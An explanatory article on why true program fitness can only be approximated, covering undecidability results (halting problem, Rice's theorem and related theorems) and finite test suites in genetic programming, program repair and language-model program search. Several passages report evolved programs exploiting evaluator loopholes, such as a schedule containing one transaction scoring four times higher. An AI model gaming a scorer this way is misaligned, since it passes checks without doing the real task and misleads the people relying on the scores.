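# Why true program fitness can only be approximated: undecidability and finite test suites

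## What does it mean to score a program?

The fitness of a computer program measures how well it does the job someone wants done. The term comes from evolutionary computation, which borrows selection and inheritance from biology, but any automatic search for programs needs such a score to decide which candidates to keep. Ideally, the score would be the share of inputs that the program will handle correctly in use. No procedure can compute that share for every program, because the halting problem is undecidable. Evaluators therefore run each candidate on a limited set of inputs, stop any run that takes too long, and count the correct answers. How close the count comes to the true fitness depends on the inputs, the time limit, and whether anyone recorded the right answers.

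A program takes an input and usually returns an output, but some programs never stop on some inputs, so they return nothing. For example, suppose a program keeps subtracting 2 from its input and stops when it reaches 0. On the input 6 it stops after three subtractions, but on 7 it passes from 1 to −1 and runs forever. Mathematicians call a rule of this kind a partial function. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a partial function on a set X as an ordinary function, with exactly one output for every input, on some subset of X. For a program, that subset consists of the inputs on which it halts. The program's text does not list these inputs, and watching the run on 7 for an hour shows only that it takes more than an hour.

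### The search loop

Langdon and colleagues (2008) give pseudocode for the standard search. A computer creates a random population of programs. It then runs each one to find its fitness, picks one or two with a probability that depends on fitness, and makes new programs from them. It repeats the last three steps until a program is good enough or it reaches the generation limit, then returns the best program so far.

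Several lines of research use this loop or something close to it. Genetic programming usually treats programs as trees and varies them by swapping branches between two parents or regrowing a branch at random. McDermott and O'Reilly (2012), in *Genetic Programming*, credit its modern form to John Koza. Automated program repair starts from a program with a known bug and searches over edited versions of it. *GenProg*, by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, uses the program's existing tests to represent both the bug and the behaviour worth keeping. In reinforcement learning on code, a language model writes several programs for one problem, an evaluator scores them on tests, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like the high scorers. Evolutionary search with language models keeps the population and selection of genetic programming but has a language model write the variations.

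A language model can consider the parent programs and their scores before it proposes a change, whereas genetic programming edits code blindly. Even so, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, sampled about a million programs from the model in their system, FunSearch, to get their results. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, gave the model tools to experiment on a program before submitting it, and a whole run of their system scores only 90 candidates besides the initial program. The tasks overlap only partly, so the comparison is loose, but the number of candidates a search must score seems to have fallen considerably.

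The user still defines the scoring in AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor at Google DeepMind. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, which is its only basis for ranking candidates.

### Where the right answers come from

To judge whether an output is correct, an evaluator needs something to compare it with. A *specification* states the correct output f(x) for each input x. A *test case* is one input together with its expected output. The source of expected outputs is the *oracle*, which Barr and colleagues define more broadly as any procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. A formal specification, an older version of the program, or a person who looks at the results can serve as an oracle.

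The oracle is usually a person. Barr and colleagues observe that most testers in industry have no formal specification and no automatic oracle, so they must check outputs by hand. Of the 694 publications on oracles that they collected from 1978 to 2012, only 56 dealt with the lack of an automatic oracle.

Some programs, such as one that computes the trillionth digit of π, can't be checked by hand either. Elaine Weyuker described them in 1982 as programs that people write "in order to determine the answer in the first place". The remedy that Barr and colleagues trace to Davis and Weyuker is a pseudo-oracle, a second program written for the same task by a different team or in a different language. If the two programs disagree, at least one is wrong, but they may agree and still share a mistake.

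Researchers who search for programs mostly handle the oracle problem by picking tasks on which it is mild. Romera-Paredes and colleagues restrict FunSearch to problems that are hard to solve but easy to evaluate. One of these asks for the largest possible cap set, a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2 in which no three different vectors sum to zero modulo 3. Nobody knew the largest size beyond six dimensions when they wrote, but a computer can check any proposed collection and count its members. Using these checks, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any known before.

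Where no such check exists, people use weaker signals. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than fifty papers on reinforcement learning for software and found that compiling and testing supply the main reward wherever the code can run and an oracle is available. For unfinished fragments of code, or for finding security flaws, researchers often reward resemblance to a reference answer instead, although a program can closely resemble the reference and still do the wrong thing.

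### True fitness, capped fitness and the measured score

Suppose that a specification f exists, and let D be the distribution of inputs that the program will meet in use. The *true fitness* of a candidate program p is the probability that p halts with the correct output on an input drawn from D:

$$F(p) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,p \text{ halts on } x \text{ and } p(x) = f(x)\,\big]$$

An evaluator cannot wait for ever, so it sets a *time limit* of t steps, a step being one basic operation of the machine. The *capped fitness* is the same probability under that limit:

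$$F_t(p) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\,p \text{ halts on } x \text{ within } t \text{ steps and } p(x) = f(x)\,\big]$$

Capped fitness never exceeds true fitness, and it rises towards true fitness as t grows. Real evaluators set the limit in seconds or minutes and treat overruns in different ways. Romera-Paredes and colleagues discard a program that exceeds its limit on time or memory. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mostly use AlphaEvolve to evolve programs that search for mathematical objects. They give each program a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and score the best object it finds.

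Nor can an evaluator try every input. It takes n test cases, with inputs x₁ to xₙ and expected outputs y₁ to yₙ, and computes the *measured score*, the share of them that p passes within the limit:

$$S(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,p \text{ halts on } x_i \text{ within } t \text{ steps and } p(x_i) = y_i\,\big]$$

The symbol **1** is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Many optimisation tasks grade each output rather than pass or fail it, and FunSearch, for example, can average these grades over its inputs. The definitions still apply, with an average grade in place of a probability.

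A program's measured score can differ greatly from its true fitness, even on a very small task. Suppose the specification asks for the larger of two 32-bit integers, and the test inputs are (1,2), (3,9) and (0,5), with expected outputs 2, 9 and 5. A candidate that always returns the second number passes all three tests, so its measured score is 1. But it is correct only when the second number is at least as large as the first. If all pairs are equally likely, its true fitness is 1/2 + 1/2³³, just over one half.

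Testing all 2⁶⁴ pairs would settle the matter, but at a billion tests a second it would take about 585 years. Lissovoi and Oliveto (2020) note more generally, in *Computational Complexity Analysis of Genetic Programming*, that running a program on all possible inputs is prohibitive or impossible. Theorists in that field therefore aim for a low generalisation error, meaning a small chance of a wrong output on a randomly drawn input.

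The figure of one half also depends on D, so a statement about fitness is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs. If the program will only receive the start and end times of meetings, in that order, the second number is always larger and "return the second number" has a true fitness of 1.

Fitness in this sense describes what a program does, and it is a poor guide to how much work would make the program correct. A candidate that compares the two numbers properly but returns the smaller one fails all three tests, although changing a single character could repair it. "Return the second number" passes them all but contains no comparison to build on. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in training. They compared a reward equal to the measured score with an all-or-nothing reward, which is 1 for passing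 every test and 0 otherwise. The measured score brought no reliable gain across three base models, although it separates many more programs from one another. Qwen3-4B, for example, solved 44.2% of held-out problems at the first attempt after training on the measured score and 46.4% after training on the all-or-nothing reward. Li and colleagues found that the measured score can reward shortcuts that happen to pass many tests and penalise programs that need only a minor fix.

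### Truncation, sampling and specification error

The gap between the true fitness and the measured score has two parts, which simple algebra separates:

$$S(p) = F(p) - \underbrace{\big(F(p) - F_t(p)\big)}_{\text{truncation error}} + \underbrace{\big(S(p) - F_t(p)\big)}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

*Truncation error* is the share of correct answers lost because the evaluator stopped the run. "Return the second number" has none, since it finishes almost at once. Another candidate starts at −2,147,483,648, counts up by one until it has reached both numbers, and returns the one it reached last. This program is correct on every pair, so its true fitness is 1, but it may need more than four billion steps. Under a limit of one million counting steps, it finishes on only about one pair in 18 million. Its truncation error is therefore almost 1, and it fails all three tests.

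*Sampling error* arises because the tests cover only some inputs. For "return the second number", it accounts for the whole gap of one half, because the second number happens to be the larger in every test. Far more sophisticated evaluators have the same weakness. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found loopholes where their verifier checked a condition, such as a function being positive, only at separate points instead of over the whole range.

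Neither quantity measures a mistake in f itself. *Specification error* is the difference between what the specification or the tests require and what the user wanted. Suppose the user's 32-bit numbers are unsigned counters, running from 0 to 4,294,967,295, but whoever wrote the specification read them as signed. A program that meets the specification perfectly then treats counters in the upper half of the range as negative, so it returns the wrong counter whenever exactly one of the two is in the upper half, which is the case for half of all pairs. Adding tests would not reveal the mistake if their expected outputs came from the same specification.

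*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) reports a more serious case in a standard benchmark. The task was to order 100 database transactions so that they finish as early as possible. The evaluator checked that no transaction was repeated, but not that all 100 were included. One search produced a program that scheduled only one transaction and scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. The score was correct under the evaluator's rules, so neither a longer time limit nor more workloads of the same kind would have changed it.

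In practice, the three errors occur together. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), an application of AlphaEvolve to algebraic geometry, the meaning of the evolved functions depends on the test set, the stopping criteria and the penalty terms in the score, among other things. The test set could introduce a sampling error, the stopping criteria a truncation error, and the penalty terms a specification error.

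The errors also differ in direction. Counting a time-out as a failure can only make the score too low. Sampling error can go either way, and if the tests are independent draws from D, it averages out to zero for any program chosen before the draw. But a search scores many candidates and keeps the best scorer, whose score tends to be too high because it is often partly due to luck. With only the three tests above, a search would keep "return the second number", which scores 1, and discard the counting program, which scores 0 even though it is right on every pair. To guard against inflated scores, Peng and colleagues try their final bin-packing programs on 100 fresh sequences of items that were not used in the search.

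## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem rule out?

An evaluator stops a run after t steps because it cannot determine whether the run would ever finish. If it could determine this in advance, it would need no time limit, because it could mark the endless runs as failures and wait for the rest. The *halting problem* is to determine, given the text of a program and an input, whether the program halts on that input.

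A yes-or-no question about programs is *decidable* if one procedure always halts with the right answer for every program. It is *semi-decidable* if some procedure halts with "yes" exactly when the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. Whether a program halts is semi-decidable, because a procedure can run the program and answer "yes" if it stops. It is not decidable, because no procedure can also answer "no" for every program that runs forever.

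### The self-contradicting program

The usual proof assumes that a solution exists and uses it to build a program that the solution gets wrong. Programs are texts, so a program can take another program's text, or even its own, as input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the argument roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that a procedure H takes any program p and any input x, always halts, and correctly answers whether p halts on x.
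2. Write a program q that takes a program p as input and calls H to find out whether p halts when given its own text. If H answers "yes", q goes into an endless loop. If H answers "no", q halts at once.
3. Run q on its own text, so that H has to answer whether q halts on q.
4. If H answers "yes", q loops forever and the answer was wrong. If H answers "no", q halts and the answer was wrong again.

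Since H was supposed to be right about every program, no such H exists. Strachey (1965) gave the argument in a few lines of code in a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Alan Turing had explained a proof to Strachey in a railway carriage in 1953, but Strachey forgot the details and felt uneasily that the proof must be long or complicated.

The proof assumes nothing about how H works, so it applies to any proposed checker. An evaluator with a time limit is in effect a checker that runs p on x for, say, a million steps and answers "no" if p has not halted by then. When the q built from this checker runs on its own text, it first calls the checker, which simulates q for a million steps. The simulated q is still inside its own call to the checker when the steps run out, so the checker answers "no", and the real q then halts after more than a million steps. Raising the limit to a billion steps does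 not help, because the new q contains the new checker and therefore runs past the new limit.

### Turing's own proof

Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper, *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in it. Turing's machines run forever and print the digits of a number, such as π in binary. He called a machine *circle-free* if it prints infinitely many digits and *circular* if it prints only finitely many. The paper's main theorem is that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine is circular or circle-free.

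Turing gives every machine a number and supposes that a tester can recognise the circle-free ones, which print digits forever. He then builds a second machine, the collector, which applies the tester to each number in turn. When it reaches the r-th circle-free machine, it computes the first r digits of that machine's output and prints the r-th. Each stage finishes, so the collector is itself circle-free. When the collector reaches its own number, the tester must therefore classify it as circle-free. If it is the r-th such machine, it must then compute its own r-th digit. It has printed only r − 1 digits so far, and its instructions for finding the next one are to run the collector until it prints that digit. It never does, so the collector is also circular, and this contradiction shows that the tester cannot exist. Turing knew a shorter proof, in which the new machine prints the opposite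 of each digit, but he worried that it would leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

He then showed that no machine can tell whether an arbitrary machine M ever prints a 0. Suppose one could. Take the versions of M in which another symbol replaces the first k zeros, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. A new machine can check these versions one after another and print a 0 as soon as it finds one that never prints a 0. If the new machine never prints a 0, M prints infinitely many zeros. A similar test works for the digit 1, and the two tests together would show whether M is circle-free.

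This printing problem is almost the same as the halting problem. Any program can be altered to print a special symbol just before it halts, so a method for predicting whether the symbol will be printed would also predict whether the program halts. Lucas (*The origins of the halting problem*, 2021) traces the halting problem itself to Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and its name to Martin Davis's 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu agree on the dates but think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since the step from printing to halting is so short.

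### Rice's theorem

Someone scoring a program wants to know more than whether it halts. H. G. Rice showed in his 1951 doctoral thesis at Syracuse University that almost all questions about what programs compute are also undecidable.

A *semantic property* of a program depends only on what the program outputs for each input and on which inputs make it run forever. "Returns the larger of its two inputs" and "halts on input 0" are both semantic properties. A property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem states that no non-trivial semantic property is decidable. The theorem excludes trivial properties because a procedure that always answers "yes" decides any property that all programs share.

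Rice (1953), in *Classes of recursively enumerable sets and their decision problems*, originally stated the result for the set of numbers that a program can output. The version for input–output behaviour has a short proof by *reduction*, which means showing that a solution to one problem could be used to solve another that is known to be unsolvable. Hendrickson, in *Rice's Theorem*, gives this proof using a checker for programs that compute the Fibonacci numbers. The proof works equally well with a checker for programs that return the larger of two numbers.

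Suppose that a checker C reads the text of any program and correctly answers whether it returns the larger of its two inputs. Take any program M and any input w, and write this proxy program:

```
def proxy(a, b):
    M(w)
    return max(a, b)
```

The proxy first runs M on w and throws the result away. If M halts on w, the proxy reaches its last line and returns the larger number for every a and b. Otherwise, it never returns anything. So C outputs "yes" for the proxy exactly when M halts on w. C takes only the proxy's text as input, which is quick to write, so nobody has to run the proxy. A working C would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

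The same argument works for any other non-trivial semantic property, with a program that has the property in place of `max`. It also assumes that a program that never halts lacks the property, as it did here. If such a program has the property, the same proof applies to the opposite property, and swapping "yes" and "no" turns a checker for either property into a checker for the other.

### From halting to fitness

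Rice's theorem concerns yes-or-no properties, whereas fitness is a number between 0 and 1, and an estimate might be useful without being exact. The proxy rules out guaranteed estimates as well. Let f be a specification that some program computes. For any machine M, let p_M be the program that first runs M and then returns f(x) for its own input x. Its true fitness can take only two values:

$$F(p_M) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M \text{ halts} \\ 0 & \text{if } M \text{ runs forever} \end{cases}$$

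Suppose a procedure could estimate F(p) for every program p with an error of less than 1/2. Its estimate for p_M would be above 1/2 if M halts and below 1/2 if not, so it would solve the halting problem. No such procedure exists. A procedure that ignores the program and always answers 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, so no method of estimating fitness has a smaller worst-case error than this constant guess.

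The same limit applies to randomized procedures. Suppose a procedure used coin tosses and, for every program, had at least a two-thirds chance of halting with a good enough estimate. An ordinary program could simulate all possible sequences of tosses, a little further each round, until sequences with a combined probability of more than one half had given estimates on the same side of 1/2. That would again solve the halting problem.

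If nobody has a program for f, as may happen on hard tasks, the construction also works with any decent program s. If s has a fitness of 0.8, running M before s gives a program whose fitness is 0.8 if M halts and 0 if it doesn't. No procedure can guarantee estimating that fitness with an error below 0.4.

A search wouldn't need exact fitness values if it could always rank two candidates by fitness, but this is undecidable too. In the earlier example of finding the larger of two 32-bit integers, the program "return the second number" has a true fitness just over one half. The proxy p_M for the same task is fitter than this program if M halts and less fit if it does not. So a procedure that always picked the fitter of two programs would solve the halting problem.

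### Approximation from below

Capped fitness avoids these difficulties if f and the probability of each input under D are computable. An algorithm can find F_t(p) to within 0.01 by listing inputs until their probabilities add up to at least 0.99, running p on each for up to t steps, and adding up the probabilities of the inputs that p gets right. This procedure always halts, and F_t(p) approaches F(p) as t grows because each correct answer takes finitely many steps.

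The same runs also give an upper bound. After t steps, p has given the right answer on some inputs and a wrong answer on others, and it is still running on the rest. Writing U_t(p) for the probability that it is still running,

$$F_t(p) \;\le\; F(p) \;\le\; F_t(p) + U_t(p)$$

If p has answered 70% of inputs correctly and 20% wrongly, for instance, its true fitness lies between 70% and 80%. Running p longer narrows the range, but the width never falls below the probability that p runs forever. For a program that halts on every input, the range shrinks toward a single value, and anyone who knows that the program always halts can compute its fitness as precisely as they like. If M never halts, the range for p_M stays at 0 to 1 however long the evaluator waits. The program from the earlier example that counts up from −2,147,483,648 still has a range of nearly 0 to 1 after a million counting steps,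 although its true fitness is 1.

No computable rule tells an evaluator how long to run each program. If some rule computed, for every program p, a time t by which the truncation error was at most 1/4, an evaluator could compute F_t(p) to within 1/8 and so approximate F(p) to within 3/8. That is impossible, because no computable proxy for F has an error below 1/2 on every program.

Kaminski and Katoen (2015), in *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination*, prove general results of this kind for programs that toss coins. They study the expected value of a variable when the program ends, counting runs that never end as 0. If coin tosses can generate D, fitness is the expected value for a program that draws x from D, runs p on it, and sets the variable to 1 if the output is f(x) and to 0 otherwise. They show that a procedure can list every rational number below the expected value, but that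 no procedure can do the same for every rational number above it. If both lists existed, an evaluator could use them to compute the expected value to any desired precision.

One of the paper's examples needs only one coin toss. On heads, the program sets the variable to 1. On tails, it runs a program Q first and then sets the variable to 1. The expected value is 1 if Q halts and 1/2 if it does not. While Q is running, the best lower bound is 1/2, which is either the exact value or half of it.

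These arguments concern all programs at once, but the fitness of a single program can also be impossible to compute to arbitrary precision. Number all programs 1, 2, 3, ..., and let u be the program that, on input n, runs program n on n and then returns f(n). Let D choose input n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If someone could compute F(u) as precisely as they liked, they could find out whether program n halts on n by increasing t until F_t(u) was less than 1/2ⁿ below F(u). If input n had not counted as a success by then, it never would, since a success would add 1/2ⁿ and push the total past F(u). The capped fitness of u is therefore a computable, increasing and bounded sequence whose limit is not computable, and Turing noted in 1936 that such sequences exist.

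### How hard the different questions are

What you can establish by running a program depends on the question you are asking about it. The table applies when f is computable and there are infinitely many possible inputs, as for a program that must sort lists of any length.

| Question about a program p | Can one general procedure confirm every "yes"? | Can one confirm every "no"? |
|---|---|---|
| Is p right on input x within t steps? | Yes | Yes |
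| Does p halt on input x? | Yes | No |
| Does p return a wrong output on some input? | Yes | No |
| Is F(p) greater than 1/2? | Yes | No |
| Is p right on every input? | No | No |
| Is p right on every input, if it is certain to halt on all of them? | No | Yes |

An evaluator that tests inputs one at a time may never find a wrong output, because p may run forever on the first input. The evaluator can avoid this by working in rounds, where round k runs p for k steps on each of the first k inputs. If p returns a wrong output on any input, some round will reveal it. A procedure can therefore confirm the property "returns a wrong output on some input" whenever it holds, even though the property is undecidable. The Rice–Shapiro theorem describes which semantic properties a procedure can confirm.

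Correctness on every input is harder, because no procedure can confirm it whenever it holds or refute it whenever it fails. The proxy p_M is correct on every input if and only if M halts, so a procedure that could always refute incorrect programs could confirm that M runs forever. Running M alongside that procedure would decide the halting problem. Now consider a program that runs M for as many steps as its input is long, then returns a wrong answer if M has halted and the right answer otherwise. This program is correct on every input if and only if M never halts, so a procedure that could always confirm correct programs would also decide the halting problem when run alongside M.

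The second program always halts, because it runs M for only a limited number of steps. So even if an evaluator knows that a program always halts, it has no general way to confirm that the program is correct. It can refute an incorrect program by going through the inputs one at a time and comparing each output with f(x) until it finds a mismatch. Rice proved a matching result for his own setting. His theorem still holds when every program under consideration is defined on all inputs. It also holds for the *primitive recursive* functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. Endless loops are therefore not the only source of undecidability, but they do prevent a guaranteed estimate of fitness. If a program always halts, the evaluator can compute its fitness to within any margin, even though it has no general way to confirm that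 the program is right on every input.

Logicians express the difference in difficulty by the form of the question. A program halts if *there is* a number of steps after which it stops, whereas it is correct if *for every* input *there is* a number of steps after which it stops with the right output. Hamkins and Nenu show that Turing's circle-free problem also has the "for every, there is" form, because for every n there must be a stage at which the machine has printed n digits, and that every question of this form can be translated into it. Kaminski and Katoen place two more questions at exactly this level of difficulty: whether an ordinary program halts on every input, and whether the expected outcome of a coin-tossing program equals a given number.

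Lucas proves that the extra "for every" makes the circle-free problem strictly harder than the halting problem, so that even a machine given correct answers to all halting questions could not decide it. The same holds for correctness on every input. Such a machine could show that any incorrect program is incorrect, because it could tell when a run would never end, but there are correct programs it could not confirm. Turing's 1936 theorem therefore concerned a problem as hard as correctness on every input, and one level above the halting problem in difficulty.

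When there are only finitely many inputs, correctness is no harder to decide than halting. A procedure can run p on every input and return "yes" once all the runs have ended correctly. Confirming a correct program on all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit numbers is difficult because it would take centuries of computing, not because of undecidability.

### What the theorems leave open

Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties. Whether a program has fewer than 100 lines, to take Hendrickson's example, is a property of its text, and an evaluator can check it by counting the lines. Whether a program halts within a million steps is not a semantic property either. A program that compares two numbers directly and one that counts up to them give the same outputs, so they share all their semantic properties, but only the first reliably finishes within a million steps. An evaluator can check whether a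 program halts in time by running it for a million steps.

The theorems restrict only one of the three errors in a measured score, truncation error, which no general procedure can bound. The measured score and the capped fitness are both computable, so the theorems don't prevent an evaluator from reducing sampling error as far as its computing resources allow. They also don't apply to specification error, the mismatch between f and what the user wanted, because they take f as given.

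The theorems also do not make any single yes-or-no question about a particular program undecidable. A given program either halts on a given input or does not, so one of two very simple procedures, "print yes" and "print no", gives the right answer. The theorems rule out one procedure that works for all programs. The earlier program that keeps subtracting 2 until it reaches 0 illustrates the difference. Hamkins and Nenu note that a procedure can recognise an endless loop that repeats itself exactly, and that the hard cases are the endless runs that never repeat. On the input 7, the program's run never repeats, but it is still easy to prove that it never halts, because subtracting 2 from an odd number leaves an odd number, and 0 is even.

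Rice's theorem leaves room to determine what some programs do, though people sometimes take it to mean that nobody can know anything about what a program does. Hendrickson opens by writing that one "can't in general figure out anything" about a program's output from its text. The words "in general" are essential, since Hendrickson adds that a checker may well be able to give a definite "yes" for some programs. Rice put the theorem almost as starkly, but immediately added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

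Such methods can even be automatic. Neither theorem rules out a checker that always halts and never gives a wrong answer, as long as it may answer "don't know". It must give that answer for infinitely many programs. If there were only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers for them would produce the impossible checker. No such checker is the best possible, since adding the right answer for a program it misses always improves it. An evaluator can also restrict which programs it accepts. It can accept only programs for a machine with a fixed amount of memory, on which halting is decidable in principle, or only programs that come with a proof of their correctness.

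## Would reading the code tell an evaluator more than running it?

An evaluator that only runs a program sees finitely many outputs, whereas the program's text determines the output on every input. Reading the text can therefore help with some programs. For example, a reader can prove that the program that keeps subtracting 2 never halts on the input 7, which no run could show, however long. But several theorems show that an evaluator using one method for all programs can learn very little from the text that it could not learn from the outputs.

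### What a general procedure can confirm

The Rice–Shapiro theorem concerns semantic properties that are semi-decidable, meaning that some procedure can confirm them whenever they hold. It states that a program has such a property if and only if some finite set of its input–output pairs guarantees it, meaning that every program that produces those pairs has the property, whatever it does on other inputs.

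A single wrong output proves that a program is wrong on some input, and a finite set of right answers proves that its true fitness is above 1/2 if those inputs have a combined probability above 1/2. No finite set of input-output pairs proves that a program sorts every list correctly, so no procedure can confirm this for every program that does. No set of pairs can prove that a program runs forever on 7 either, because another program could produce the same pairs and also halt on 7.

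To see why finitely many pairs must be enough, let V be the procedure that confirms the property, and let p be a program that has it. A theorem of Stephen Kleene's shows that we can always write a program r that refers to its own text. On input x, r runs V on r for x steps. If V has answered "yes" by then, r loops forever. Otherwise, r runs p on x and returns the result. If V never answered "yes", r would behave exactly like p and have the property, so V would have failed to confirm it. V must therefore answer "yes" after some number of steps, say 5,000. So r has the property, although it halts only on inputs below 5,000, where it copies p. A similar construction shows that adding more pairs never destroys the property.

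An evaluator that cannot read p can therefore confirm whatever V confirms by running p. It collects input-output pairs in rounds, turns each finite set of pairs into a lookup table that loops forever on all other inputs, and runs V on these tables. V confirms at least one of these tables exactly when p has the property.

### Programs that are certain to halt

The program r relies on an endless loop, but even if the evaluator knew that every candidate halts on every input, reading the code would tell it no more than running it for yes-or-no decisions. Georg Kreisel, Daniel Lacombe and Joseph Shoenfield proved this, as did Grigori Tseitin independently. Suppose a judge J correctly decides some semantic property for every program that always halts. By their theorem, for each such program p there is a number N such that J gives the same answer for every always-halting program that agrees with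 p on the inputs up to N.

Suppose, for example, that J could decide whether an always-halting program returns the larger of two whole numbers of any size. Its "yes" for the correct program `max` would depend only on pairs in which neither number exceeds some N. But then J would also have to answer "yes" for this program:

```
def late(a, b):
    if max(a, b) <= N:
        return max(a, b)
    return min(a, b)
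```

This program is right on every pair that J's answer depends on, and wrong on every later pair of unequal numbers. So J cannot exist. The proof also shows how to compute a suitable N from the texts of J and `max`.

The theorem assumes that J treats programs with the same behaviour alike. Real checkers often do not, but they still cannot approve exactly the correct programs, since a checker that did could be used to solve the halting problem.

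Errors on late inputs may lower fitness only slightly. If only one input in a million exceeds N, `late` has a true fitness of at least 0.999999.

### What the length of a program adds

Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, work out exactly what a program's text adds to the values of the function it computes. They start from four classical results, which answer the question of whether the text helps an evaluator that already has access to the values:

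| Programs considered | Does the text help to decide a property? | Does it help to confirm every "yes"? |
|---|---|---|
| All programs | No (Rice) | No (Rice–Shapiro) |
| Programs that always halt | No (Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin) | Yes (Friedberg) |

Their main theorem explains the one "yes". For a wide class of tasks, a program's text is exactly as useful as its values together with an upper bound on the length of the shortest program that computes them. The text provides such a bound through its own length, since the shortest program can't be longer. In general, nobody can reconstruct a program from its values and a length bound, so the text contains more information than these, but no procedure can use the extra information for these tasks.

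In 1958, Richard Friedberg found a property for which the bound helps. A program that prints an endless sequence of 0s and 1s has the property if the sequence is all 0s, or if it begins with n 0s and a 1 and some program shorter than log₂(n) − 1 bits prints that beginning. Suppose an evaluator has a 10-bit program and reads the first 4,096 digits of its output. If they are all 0, the property holds. Either no 1 ever comes, or it comes after at least 4,096 0s, in which case log₂(n) − 1 is at least 11 and the 10-bit program is short enough. If a 1 does appear among those digits, the evaluator searches for a short enough program that prints the same beginning, and answers "yes" if it finds one. Without the length bound, no number of 0s would be enough, because a 1 might still come later and complete a beginning that no short enough program prints.

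The length of a program thus limits where its behaviour can change. This limit is of little help in testing software, because a short program can specify very large numbers. For example, `late` is still only a few lines long when N is 10 to the power of 1,000.

Hoyrup and Rojas also find tasks for which a program's text tells an evaluator more than the values and the bound do. For example, an evaluator that could get the answer to every halting question could tell from the text whether the program will ever produce any output, whereas someone watching the output can never be sure that it will stay blank. In other such tasks, the result is itself an infinite object of a particularly complicated kind.

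The text can help even with yes-or-no decisions if the programming language allows only programs that always halt. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* characterises what an evaluator can decide from the text in such languages. If Friedberg's condition counts only programs in one of these languages, the evaluator can run all the short ones and answer "no" when none of them prints the right beginning.

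These results concern what an evaluator can find out eventually, but reading the code might still save much time. Complexity theorists study this question with Boolean circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates. A circuit with n input bits has only 2ⁿ possible inputs, so an evaluator can determine the function it computes by trying them all, but this quickly becomes impractical as n grows. The Black-Box Hypothesis, which Boaz Barak and colleagues proposed in 2001, holds that if a fast randomized algorithm can decide a property of that function by reading the circuit, another fast randomized algorithm can decide it by running the circuit, given only a bound on the circuit's size.

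Nobody has proved or refuted the hypothesis in this form. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, a famous open conjecture. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, give evidence that refuting it would be hard too, since certain kinds of counterexample would yield a surprisingly fast way to check whether a circuit ever outputs 1. Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, prove versions of the hypothesis for much weaker readers. For instance, a reader that is itself a polynomial-size circuit with a fixed number of layers can decide only trivial semantic properties of general circuits.

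### Selecting programs by running them

Genetic programming ignores the structure of its candidates when it scores them. Teytaud (2007), in *Slightly beyond Turing's computability for studying genetic programming*, asks whether a method that analysed a program could do better. Teytaud shows that no procedure can guarantee to shorten every always-halting program to near the shortest possible length without changing what it computes. This holds even if the limit on the result's length is a million times the shortest length, or any other fixed function of it.

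The proof uses programs that return 1 on every input. The shortest of them has a fixed length, so only finitely many results satisfy the rule for such programs, and a table can list them all. If the shortening procedure existed, one could decide whether an always-halting program x returns 1 on every input by shortening x and looking up the result in the table. But that question is undecidable, so the procedure cannot exist. Similar results hold for speed and memory use, and for randomized procedures that need to succeed only two-thirds of the time.

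A search can do better if it doesn't have to signal when it has finished. Suppose it receives an endless supply of examples, each an input drawn from D with its correct output. After each new example, it selects the program that fits all the examples so far and minimizes some measure, such as the program's length plus its average running time on the examples. Teytaud proves that, with probability 1, every program selected after some point has a true fitness of 1, and that the measure approaches the lowest value possible for such a program. The theorem assumes that some program computes f with a finite average running time.

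The cost of that correct program settles near a fixed value, which sets an upper bound on the cost of any program that can have the lowest cost. Only finitely many programs are short enough to stay under this bound, and each one whose fitness is below 1 will eventually fail an example. An upper bound also lets the search avoid the halting problem. A lookup table of the examples always fits them, so the search can discard any program that exceeds the table's cost without knowing whether the program would ever halt.

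*Why Simulation-Based Approachs with Combined Fitness are a Good Approach* (Teytaud, 2006) shows why a search should score programs on both length and running time. A search that rewards only speed will pick huge lookup tables, which are very fast on the examples and useless on other inputs. Finding the shortest program that fits even a finite set of examples is uncomputable, because some short candidates may run forever. Genetic programming often penalises long programs, and the paper's theorem gives a reason for this. The theorem does not give the number of examples needed, and the search it describes goes through every program up to a certain length, which is feasible only for tiny programs. The search also gives no sign when it has reached a correct program.

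Teytaud's last theorem limits how quickly any method can find a program of at most S bits that prints a given number within T steps. The obvious method is to run every program of up to S bits for T steps. In Teytaud's setting, T grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ while S grows only like log n, so there are few programs to try and most of the time is spent on the length of each run. According to the theorem, every method, even one that analyzes the programs' code, needs at least T/p(n) steps, where p is some polynomial.

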